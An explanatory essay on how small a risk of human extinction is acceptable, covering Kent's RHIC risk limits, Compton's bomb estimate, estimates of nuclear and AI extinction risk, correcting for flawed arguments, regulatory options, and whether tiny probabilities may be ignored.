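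The objection is stronger against the limit of 10⁻¹⁵. The chance that basic research leads to a discovery that saves huge numbers of lives is small, but it could easily be larger than one in a quadrillion. He conceded that such a limit might then be too strict. He added, however, that benefits can make a risk worth taking but not negligible, and Brookhaven had told the public that the risk was negligible.

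Other critics called his limits utopian because applying them everywhere might halt much human activity. He replied that nobody had shown this, and that physicists could probably have made the RHIC bounds much tighter with more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments. He thought people had to accept that some research would still be delayed or cancelled. He wanted scientists and the public to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and to hear from experts with no stake in it.

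Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed another standard, the asteroid test. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. If such an impact has at least a one in ten chance of wiping out humanity, the natural risk of extinction from these impacts is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per year. Under the test, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is below 10⁻⁹ per year. In a more cautious version, it must be very far below that level.

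Under the less cautious version of the test, the CERN group's bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year narrowly fails. The Brookhaven committee's strongest bound passes easily, but its weakest fails by a factor of a thousand. The result also depends on which asteroid collisions are used as the benchmark. Chevalier's figure for a collision that could bring down civilisation was 1 in 700,000 per year, which would make the test more than a thousand times laxer.

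Kent found that many thoughtful people accept the test and many others think it irrational, and he sided with the critics. Almost everyone now alive will die within 120 years anyway, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by saying that the deaths were negligible next to natural deaths. He also pointed out that the danger from asteroids is avoidable, a reply strengthened by NASA's successful deflection in 2022. The test also ignores combined risk, as a separate limit for each plant does. A thousand projects could each pass at just under 10⁻⁹ per year and together create a risk of nearly one in a million per year.

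### Compton's three in a million

The physicist Arthur Compton, who led part of the atomic bomb project, reportedly did set a limit before going ahead. In 1942, some of the scientists planning the bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Compton described his reasoning years later to the novelist Pearl Buck. According to her 1959 article, quoted in AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. "Calculation proved the figures slightly less", she wrote, and the project continued.

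Three in a million is 150 times the CERN group's bound for RHIC. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton was weighing it against something much worse than the loss of a physics experiment. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts that he and Robert Oppenheimer feared Germany would build the bomb first. Even so, Buck quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Germany surrendered before the first test in July 1945, which removed the strongest reason for taking the risk.

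The number probably did not come from a calculation. In the technical report on the question, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller argued from established physics that the reaction could not plausibly spread. The report contained no probability, and Kent could not see how anyone would derive one from it. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, wrote in 1976 that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but "simply impossible". In 2000 he told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had been a little less absolute soon after the war, when he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time.

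Later writers have also misreported the figure. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Compton never disputed Buck's account, though he died only three years after it appeared. Kent infers that Compton probably did give the figure, and that he considered a real risk of that size to be at the limit of what was acceptable. The story, which some current AI proposals take as a model, is therefore evidence of the risk one scientist would tolerate in wartime, but not of how dangerous the test was.

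Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, has named a far higher limit for AI. AI Impacts quotes him as saying he might accept a risk of up to 2% if humanity would learn the answers to its greatest questions. A 2% risk of everyone dying would mean 160 million expected deaths.

### Whether deaths are worse when they come together

Kent argued that expected deaths, if anything, understate how bad a catastrophic risk is. He relied on two principles from risk analysis. One is that people prefer a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss, which is why they buy insurance. The other is that N deaths are at least N times as bad for society as one. Together they imply that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people is at least as bad as certainly killing 120.

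Both principles are plausible for money, since losing a thousand dollars hurts a person more if they have already lost half their savings. They are less obviously true of lives, because the thousandth person killed in an accident loses as much as the first, and it isn't clear why the other deaths should make that loss count for more.

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that a concern for fairness can even point the other way. Suppose that a dangerous job will certainly kill one particular worker and leave a colleague unharmed. The employer could instead give each of them an independent 50% chance of dying. Expected deaths are one in both cases, and many people would prefer the second arrangement because it is fairer. But under it there is a one in four chance that nobody dies, a one in two chance that one worker dies, and a one in four chance that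 both do. Let c(1) and c(2) be the badness of one death and of two. Anyone who judges only by the number of deaths and prefers the equal risks must think that

½ c(1) + ¼ c(2) < c(1),

which means that c(2) is less than twice c(1). This contradicts Kent's second principle. Someone who holds this view should also prefer a coin toss that kills both workers or neither to the certain death of one.

A threat of extinction is shared about as equally among the world's people as a risk can be. A regulator who considered only deaths and wanted risk shared equally might prefer a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people to a hazard certain to kill 8,000 people in one town.

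Keeney's result does not prove that this preference is right. The employer could also toss a coin to decide which worker takes the job. Both workers would then face the same risk and exactly one would die, so fairness would not require risking both deaths. A person can therefore care about equal risks and also dread catastrophes, but only if they don't judge every option by its death toll alone.

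The evidence is mixed on whether people give extra weight to large accidents. In a survey about safety on the London Underground, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes found no sign that people would pay more per life to prevent large accidents than small ones, although they would pay about 50% more to prevent a death on the Underground than one on the roads (*Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, 1995). Momal, in *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*, found that a panel of nuclear safety professionals did give large accidents extra weight, but their views may differ from the public's. Governments aren't consistent either. *How safe is safe enough?*, a thesis by Ruben Jongejan, notes that Dutch industrial rules give large death tolls extra weight, while Dutch cost-benefit studies of flood defences count every death equally.

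All of this concerns accidents with survivors. Human extinction would leave no society to disrupt and nobody to hold responsible, so the reasons HSE gives for people minding large accidents more would not apply. If extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths, the main reason must be something else.

### The loss of future generations

The usual answer is that extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who might have lived later. Kent tests this by asking whether it would be far worse if everyone died than if almost everyone did, assuming the planet stayed habitable. The number of immediate deaths is nearly the same, so anyone who answers yes must give great weight to what would have come afterwards.

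He thought nobody yet knew what most people would answer. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber later put a similar question to about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States, in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). Most did not consider extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left some survivors, apparently because they were thinking about the immediate deaths. More people judged it uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, and especially when the future humanity would lose was very good. It's hard to say which of these answers a regulator should treat as public opinion.

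Kent had two reasons for counting future lives fully. He saw no good reason to favour an unknown contemporary over an unknown successor, and he thought people's lives matter largely because they belong to a continuing human history. He also found support in the radiation guidance, under which people living at any future time were to be protected at least as well as people alive now. But that guidance is about protecting future people from harm if they exist, which doesn't imply any duty to make sure they exist.

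Many philosophers reject such a duty. They argue that nobody suffers a loss if nobody exists to miss out. Jan Narveson wrote in *Moral Problems of Population* (1973) that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argued similarly in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017) that causing extinction would be wrong because of what it did to people already alive, not because it kept others from existing. Kent admitted that he found it hard to say who would lose out if future generations never existed, though he thought both those generations and the people left without descendants would.

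Most people think it would be wrong to have a child who would only suffer. If a possible person's misery is a reason not to create them, defenders of neutrality need to explain why that person's happiness would be no reason to create them.

This dispute doesn't change the assessment of the RHIC bounds. Even without counting future lives, Kent's limit is 10⁻¹⁵ per year, and the CERN group's bound is about two million times higher. Someone who thinks his limit is far too strict could raise it by a factor of 100,000, and the bound would still exceed it, so the bound would not be enough on its own.

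Counting future lives matters more when someone tries to set a numerical risk limit, because nobody knows how many there might be. AI Impacts cites estimates from 10¹³ to 10⁵⁴. The highest would lower Kent's limit from 10⁻²² to about 10⁻⁵⁹, far below what physicists could show an experiment's risk to be. But a discovery that slightly improved humanity's chances of survival would also be worth an enormous number of lives. Whether to run an experiment could then depend on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, with no evidence to settle it.

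## Estimating the probability of something that has never happened

Officials can measure the risk of dying on American roads by counting deaths. They recorded 39,254 in 2024, and chance alone would typically change a total of that size by only about 200, or half a percent. Human extinction has never happened, so analysts must rely on indirect evidence, such as humanity's survival so far, the death tolls of past wars and the judgement of experts. Their published estimates of the yearly risk of extinction through nuclear war, for example, differ by a factor of more than ten million.

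### Humanity's survival so far

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the age of the species to limit how high the natural risk can be. If extinction has a constant rate μ per year, the chance of surviving for t years is

e^(−μt).

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be 10%. The wider genus *Homo* is about 2 million years old, and applying the same 10% standard to it gives the tightest bound, 1 in 870,000 per year.

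That last figure is less certain than it looks, because one in ten lineages with exactly that risk would survive for 2 million years. By the one-in-a-million standard, the bound for the genus rises to 1 in 140,000.

The method covers natural hazards that nobody has thought of, which adding up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and so on would miss. But it assumes that the risk today is no higher than it was for our ancestors, who did not face nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens. Applied to the 81 years since 1945, the same formula with the 10% standard excludes only risks above about 2.8% a year. A risk that high would give humanity a 94% chance of dying out within a century, so surviving the nuclear age to date rules out very little, and there is no record for AI systems more capable than people.

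Survival is also problematic as evidence, because nobody would be left to record an extinction. Suppose that a thousand planets like ours each invented nuclear weapons 81 years ago. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, about 440 still have historians, and if it is 0.01%, about 990 do. In both cases, every historian finds an unbroken record of survival. This is an *observation selection effect*, in which the evidence people can find depends on their having survived to look for it.

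Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their bounds. They assumed that early humans had to pass some further step, such as developing language or writing, before anyone could study the past. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the bounds change by no more than a factor of two, however slow the rate is. A species that usually dies out within 1,000 years would have to produce scientists unusually fast, and they would find a record of about 1,000 years, whereas ours is about 200,000 years long. The argument fails if scientists always take close to 200,000 years to appear, but the researchers think this implausible because biological and cultural change nearly always involves chance. The effect hardly matters for the nuclear age, because that record rules out so little even when taken at face value.

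### Near misses and fault trees

Close calls are more common than catastrophes, so analysts can at least count them. In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, counted one crisis as serious as the Cuban Missile Crisis in 50 years, or 2% a year. He put the chance that such a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50%, and the chance that this would grow into a full-scale war also at 10 to 50%. Multiplying the three gives an annual chance of full-scale nuclear war between 0.02% and 0.5%.

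The crisis rate is based on a single historical case, but the other two numbers are guesses, and they account for the whole 25-fold range. A near miss is also ambiguous, because the Cuban missile crisis might show how easily a war could start or that leaders back down when the danger becomes obvious.

Engineers use a similar method, the *fault tree*, which breaks an accident down into the smaller failures that would cause it. The Reactor Safety Study did this for reactors, whose pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to know the rates. In a fault tree for nuclear war, one step might be a president believing a false alarm, and nobody knows the rate for that. Analysts can also miss a path to disaster, which makes the estimated probability too low. Even a perfect fault tree for nuclear war would not show how likely the war is to kill everyone.

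### Extrapolating from past wars

Wars have killed from a few dozen people to tens of millions, and an analyst can estimate the chance of one that kills everyone by fitting a curve to those death tolls and extending it. Vasco Grilo, who writes about catastrophic risks on the Effective Altruism Forum, did this with conflicts from 1400 to 2000 in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* He fitted 111 types of curve to the deadliest tenth of years. The median estimate of yearly extinction risk was zero, and the 95th percentile was about 5%. He rejected the 5% estimate because, at that rate, humanity would have had only about a 1 in 28 trillion chance of surviving those six centuries.

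Even with one type of curve, the estimate can depend heavily on which years researchers fit it to. Stephen Clare used a Pareto distribution, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes a war rarer by the same factor, and estimated a 0.95% chance of extinction from war between 2023 and 2099, or about 1 in 8,000 per year. Grilo gets a similar result when he fits the same type of curve to nearly half of his years, but when he uses only the 32 deadliest, his estimate falls to about 9 in a trillion. He trusts the second result more because those years are closest to the event he wants to predict. But even the worst year killed only about 1% of the world's population, so he has to extend the curve a hundredfold beyond it.

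The data are also unreliable. Peter Brecke, who compiled them, suggested that the records for 1400 might include only 3 to 5% of the deaths, but called this estimate "not much better than a wild-assed guess". Grilo's correction for the missing deaths moves the deadliest years from the two world wars to the early seventeenth century, around the Thirty Years' War. In *Can a war cause human extinction? Once again, not on priors*, Grilo and Clare also disagree about whether to model deaths per war or the share of humanity killed each year.

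Most of these wars were fought without nuclear weapons. Grilo replies that weapons improved throughout the period and the pattern of deaths still suggests a tiny risk. That is some evidence against assuming that every new weapon makes extinction likely, but no earlier improvement let one country destroy another's cities within hours.

### Ord and Grilo on nuclear war

Ord estimates that nuclear war has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe over a century, which is about 1 in 100,000 per year. In *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, Grilo puts the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war at 5.93 × 10⁻¹², or about 6 in a trillion. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) estimated the chance that nuclear war would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100. The median was 0.55%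 among nuclear risk specialists and 0.074% among superforecasters.

| Estimate for nuclear war | Outcome | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament specialists | Extinction | 1 in 14,000 |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 |
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction | 1 in 105,000 |
| Grilo | Extinction | 1 in 170 billion |

Grilo's figure is the geometric mean of two estimates (the square root of their product). The first, 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰, is the product of three probabilities: a 1.31% yearly chance of a nuclear attack, which he takes from a forecasting website; a 4.22% chance that an attack would leave the world unable to grow enough food; and a one-in-a-million chance that such a shortage would cause extinction. The second, 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, is his estimate from the history of wars.

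Grilo's first two probabilities imply about a 5% chance per century of a war that leaves the world short of food. Ord's figure for a full-scale nuclear war is also 5% per century. So they roughly agree about how likely the disaster is, and disagree mostly about what would happen afterwards. Ord's numbers imply about a 1 in 50 chance that a full-scale war would lead to an existential catastrophe, whereas Grilo puts the chance of extinction after a food shortage at 1 in a million.

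Grilo's estimate of one in a million comes from the fact that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. A commenter objected that this is a species' risk in an ordinary year, whereas Grilo needs the risk in a year of global famine. The commenter added that, by the same logic, nuclear war would not increase the risk, since it would be one in a million with or without a war. Grilo answered that humans normally produce about twice the food they need, so only a severe shortage would put them in the position of an ordinary mammal. That explains why the risk in an ordinary year might be lower than one in a million, but it gives little reason to think the risk in a famine is only one in a million.

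There are better reasons to expect survivors. Some countries would still be able to feed themselves. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* also explains that the worst projections assume that international food trade stops and farmers adapt little, while studies that assume continued trade and rapid adaptation find that most or even all famine deaths might be preventable. These reasons favour a figure well below 1 in 50, but they don't show that it should be one in a million.

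The square root also affects the result, making it about 93 times lower than the product of the three probabilities and 47 times lower than an ordinary average of the two inputs.

Part of the gap arises because Ord includes any permanent loss of humanity's potential, while Grilo counts only extinction between 2025 and 2050. One of Grilo's critics agreed that Ord's figure is too high for direct extinction, but argued that most of the danger is indirect, because a war might release stockpiles of biological weapons or leave a dictatorship in control of advanced AI. A commenter on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* takes a middle position, arguing that the chance of nuclear weapons alone directly causing extinction by 2100 is so far below 0.1% that precautions should be judged mainly by the ordinary deaths they prevent.

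### Surveys and forecasts about AI

No past wars or famines resemble a catastrophe caused by AI, so nearly all published estimates of its probability are opinions. In the best-known survey, from 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without setting a deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

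Organisers of a public debate about extinction at Harvard asked the audience a slightly altered version of the question beforehand, and the median answer was between 40 and 60%. In a survey of 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields before a summit in February 2026, the median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Both groups are probably more worried than most people.

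The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a more precise question, about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results from May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. For a catastrophe by 2030, the median estimates in the same two scenarios were 0.08% and 1%.

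| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Over 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |

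Combining the LEAP figures into one number requires the probability of each scenario. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance, although a commenter there argues that the organisers misreported the answers. If the risk in the remaining, moderate scenario is between the risks in the other two, the overall risk is between about 4% and 8%.

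Lower thresholds for catastrophe produce much higher probability estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The examples of "catastrophic" included a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, either of which humanity would survive.

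Some researchers at the leading companies are far more pessimistic than the medians. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several of their statements. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. That condition matters when considering a mandate, because a forecast that assumes regulation already includes some of the regulation's benefit.

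*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that when AI researchers described their concerns in their own words, most were more immediate and social than extinction. This is compatible with surveys that ask for a probability of extinction, since someone can put it at 5% and still worry more about harms that have already begun.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models gave a median answer of 10% to the 2023 question, with nine in ten answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is poor evidence about the risk, because the models learned from much of the same human writing.

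A larger problem is that nobody can check these forecasts in time. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain every day for a year can count the rainy days and see whether the number was about right. If humanity reaches 2100, its survival won't show whether the forecasters who said 0.38% or those who said 3% were closer.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculation that produces a tiny probability has a further weakness, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out with a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument about it is sound. Then

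P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A scientific report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is correct. Suppose that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The formula gives

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

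or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

The chance that an argument is flawed may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. An argument can fail in its background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in its arithmetic. If these have a 99.9%, 99% and 99.9% chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 1.2% chance of being flawed.

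The physicist Michelangelo Mangano once described the probability that CERN's Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster as below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) warns courts against relying on such numbers, because the estimate is far more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen. If the estimate had a one in a billion chance of being flawed, and a one in a billion chance of disaster if it were, the risk would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is still minute but 22 orders of magnitude higher than Mangano's figure.

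The formula is a serious problem for Grilo's estimate. If there is a 1% chance that his reasoning is wrong and Ord's figure is right, the yearly risk is at least one in 10 million, about 17,000 times his estimate. For his figure to be correct within a factor of two, the chance that he is wrong in this way would have to be less than about one in 1.7 million.

Grilo thinks this reasoning proves too much, because it would also imply that people have a real chance of growing ten metres tall, given how complicated the human body is. A critic replied that scientists have measured vast numbers of people, whereas nobody has observed a full-scale nuclear war. Biologists also know independent reasons why a ten-metre human could not stand up. Such reasons can make the formula's other unknown, P(X | not A), tiny. There are some for nuclear war, such as the survival of remote communities, but they are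 much less conclusive than the biological ones.

Ord and colleagues answer two other objections. The first is that uncertainty about an argument could lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has hardly any room to fall. The second is that no argument is ever certain, but adding an independent argument makes it much less likely that both are wrong. The correction is small for large risks, where it might change 10% to 10.001%, so it doesn't support high estimates of AI risk, which could just as well fall if the reasoning behind them is flawed.

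### What a regulator can do with such estimates

One option is to average the estimates, but the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary average of Ord's and Grilo's yearly figures is about 1 in 200,000, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1 in 130 million. The ordinary average makes more sense if each figure is equally likely to be right, because a 50% chance of a 1 in 100,000 risk is a 1 in 200,000 risk. But a single very high estimate can raise it a great deal. A single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean zero, and 10 of the 161 people who answered the tournament's question about nuclear extinction gave zero. Either average depends largely on which experts are chosen, as the gap between AI researchers and the Harvard audience shows.

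A regulator could act only on the lowest credible figure. Precautions justified on that basis should satisfy even the sceptics. Grilo, for example, puts the yearly risk of extinction from AI at about 1 in 100,000. This is within the British limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public but ten times the level that the British regulator calls broadly acceptable, so developers would still have to reduce it as far as reasonably practicable. However, one in twenty tournament participants put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about one in a million or less, which would require no precautions. Someone would have to decide whether those participants are credible. Companies would also have a strong incentive to commission low estimates, and very low estimates are the most vulnerable to hidden mistakes.

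*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues for precaution on the grounds that the worse an outcome would be, the lower the probability at which people should act. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster without any large statistical trials. Waiting for better numbers may be more dangerous than acting without them. The usual objection is that such a principle would forbid almost anything if someone claimed a large enough harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. That is a fair reply, but it relies on the same estimates whose weakness made precaution attractive. Precautions can also lead to deaths, for instance by delaying medicines, and a regulator can't weigh one danger against another without at least rough probabilities.

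Asking people whether a risk exceeds what they would accept may be easier than asking them for a percentage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) found that most of the national security experts surveyed thought the risk of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed the most they would accept for the sake of leading the world in AI. A regulator can learn from such answers that many informed people want more caution, but not how large the risk is.

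Regulators could also make the developer prove that a technology is safe, as they do with medicines and aircraft. The developer knows the product best and profits from it, and under this rule uncertainty counts against the party that can do most to reduce it. But the formula of Ord and colleagues shows how demanding the proof would be. Suppose a company argues that its AI system cannot cause extinction this year, and the regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed and a 1% chance of extinction if it is. The risk is then 1 in 2,000, five times the British limit. A second, fully independent argument of the same quality would reduce it to

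0.05 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 1 in 40,000,

which meets the limit. So the burden is not impossible in principle. In practice, two safety arguments from the same company are likely to share assumptions, and the regulator would have to guess the 5% and the 1%. An over-cautious official could block a valuable technology simply by guessing high.

American agencies may not be able to adopt this rule on their own. In the benzene case, the Supreme Court struck down a limit that OSHA had set by putting the burden of proof on industry. Congress could write a different rule for AI. Shifting the burden of proof would be of little use against nuclear war, because governments own the weapons and don't need a regulator's permission to keep them.

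## Whether very small probabilities may be ignored

Some philosophers think that people should treat a probability below a certain level as zero, however bad the outcome would be. If they are right, the case for a mandate could fail even when the estimate of the risk is reliable, because the probability is too small to count.

The French naturalist Buffon proposed such a level in a 1777 essay, translated into English by Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*. He reasoned that people fear death more than anything, yet a healthy man of 56 doesn't worry that he will die within a day. According to Buffon's mortality tables, the odds that such a man would survive the day were 10,189 to 1. Buffon rounded this to 10,000 and concluded that any smaller chance should be treated as zero. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli objected that the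 tables included men who were already ill and did worry, and suggested 1 in 100,000 instead. Buffon accepted the point but thought a tenfold change excessive. The philosopher Condorcet also used mortality figures and arrived at 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death for a man of 47 and a man of 37, which he thought would worry nobody.

In *Memoirs of My Life and Writings*, Gibbon replied that people are calm about the chance of dying today because they don't think about it. He asked whether anyone would feel easy if a public lottery were about to pick one of 10,000 names for immediate death.

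Buffon's number also depends on his choice of a day as the unit. At odds of 10,189 to 1 each day, a man has about a 3.5% chance of dying within a year and 30% within ten years, even if his health never declines. If he treated each day's risk as zero, he would never make a will. Buffon considered a similar objection, that a man who accepts money from a friend for safekeeping records it in writing the same day, as if he might die overnight. He answered that the man does this out of honesty to the owner, not fear. But that means people do take precautions against risks this small when someone else would bear the loss, and regulators are always in that position.

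Regulators have a similar idea, often called *de minimis* risk, meaning a risk too small to regulate. They set the level much lower than Buffon did. HSE's "broadly acceptable" line of 1 in a million is a hundred times lower than his and covers a whole year. Even that risk would cause 70 deaths a year if everyone in a country of 70 million bore it.

### Seat belts and fanaticism

Philosophers have recently returned to small probabilities because of cases where the stakes are enormous. *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by Greaves and MacAskill, compares saving 1,000 people for certain with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million people in expectation, a thousand times as many, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let 1,000 people die and save no one. Fanaticism is the view that a large enough payoff can justify any sacrifice, however unlikely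 the payoff is. Critics have this view in mind when they compare spending on preventing extinction to Pascal's mugging.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that wearing a helmet for a 35-mile bicycle ride, or a seat belt for a 500-mile drive, guards against a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody considers it fanatical. They think $1 billion of well-chosen spending on AI safety would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. That chance is at least ten times higher, so by their reasoning it isn't fanatical for a society to spend the money.

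They are less sure about individuals. If a $10 billion programme has that effect, a donor who contributes $10,000 lowers the risk by 1 in 100 billion. (They give 1 in 10 billion, which would be right for a $1 billion programme.) The closest everyday example they could find was wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about 1 in a billion, and they suspect that people have other reasons for wearing one.

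One reply is that wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort, while a fanatic would give up almost anything for a tiny chance. On the earlier American figures, a belt prevents about one death in 373,000 journeys of 500 miles. At $14.2 million per death, that is worth about $38 per journey, or 8 cents a mile, which easily justifies a few seconds' effort. The example therefore counts against treating a one-in-a-million chance as zero, since even those few seconds would then be wasted, but it doesn't show that anyone should make a large sacrifice for such a chance. Greaves and MacAskill arguably need only the first point, because once a probability counts at all, an ordinary cost-benefit test can determine how much to spend on it.

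### One mile at a time

Another reply is that a long drive can be divided into one-mile drives. A driver who judges each mile separately and ignores any risk below one in a million will never fasten her seat belt, although her lifetime risk of dying on American roads is about 1 in 110. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because she can divide the drive into shorter stretches.

The risk of a catastrophe can be divided in the same way. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) gives the example of extinction from an asteroid that strikes between one and two in the afternoon on 4 January 2055. Ord's 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over a century is about 1 in 9 million for any particular hour. Someone who ignored probabilities that small and considered each hour separately could ignore the risk for the whole century.

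The usual reply is to judge repeated choices together, adding up their risks and ignoring them only if the total is below the threshold. Kosonen attributes this view to Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith, two philosophers who defend ignoring small probabilities. On this view, the driver has to choose between always wearing a seat belt and never wearing one, and a total risk of 1 in 110 is far too large to ignore.

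It isn't obvious which choices to group together. Suppose someone will drive only 300 miles in her life and cycle only 20. At Greaves and MacAskill's rates, each activity carries a risk of about 0.6 in a million. With a threshold of one in a million, she needs neither a seat belt nor a helmet if she considers the activities separately, but she needs both if she considers them together. Hardly any risk will be small enough to ignore if she groups every choice that might kill her, but the slicing problem returns if she groups only choices that are almost identical.

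### When many people ignore the same risk

A driver can commit herself to a habit, and she is the one who suffers if the risks add up. A donor who gives ten dollars, by contrast, has almost no influence on what strangers give, which is a reason to assess her contribution alone. But if a million dollars would make a real difference, it shouldn't matter whether it comes from one rich person or from 100,000 people who give ten dollars each.

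Suppose that each of 8 billion people could avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a painful death by putting up with a trivial inconvenience. If everyone follows a rule of ignoring probabilities below a threshold slightly above one in a million, nobody accepts the inconvenience, and about 8,000 people die. They might all agree that 8,000 painful deaths are much worse than 8 billion trivial inconveniences, even though each of them followed the rule correctly.

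Someone who defends the threshold could accept this result and say that the 8,000 were unlucky, since they gambled only with their own lives. That reply is much harder to defend if each person's inconvenience would have protected a stranger. It also doesn't help an official who decides for everyone, because the official can be practically certain that thousands will die and so has no small probability to ignore. The motorist and the safety official in the 1978 seat belt study differed in the same way.

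The seat belt argument doesn't apply directly to extinction. If a hazard would kill everyone at once, the official faces the same one-in-a-million chance as everyone else, and counting more people doesn't raise that chance. Kosonen makes this point about a stranger who promises vast magical rewards to anyone who pays him. However many people pay, the chance that any of them benefits stays tiny, because he either has the power or doesn't.

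But precautions against a shared hazard can still add up. In another of Kosonen's examples, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of doing so. Say there are 10 million of them, each with an independent 1 in 2 million chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − e⁻⁵ ≈ 99%.

If every operator ignores chances below one in a million and wants to save the small cost of a launch, nobody fires and the asteroid hits. Kosonen concludes that people who ignore small probabilities must consider what everyone can achieve together, or else follow a rule that leads them all to disaster. She admits it is unclear who "everyone" includes. If it leaves out future generations or inhabitants of other planets, the same problem can arise between them and us. But if it includes them, what an operator should do depends on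 how many of them face similar choices, which nobody knows.

### The case for a threshold and its costs

The idea of ignoring small probabilities began with a puzzle about gambling. In the St Petersburg game, someone flips a fair coin until it lands on heads and wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. The expected prize is

½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …,

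which is infinite, though few people would pay much to play. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring the very unlikely prizes. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, only the first 13 terms count and the game is worth $13.

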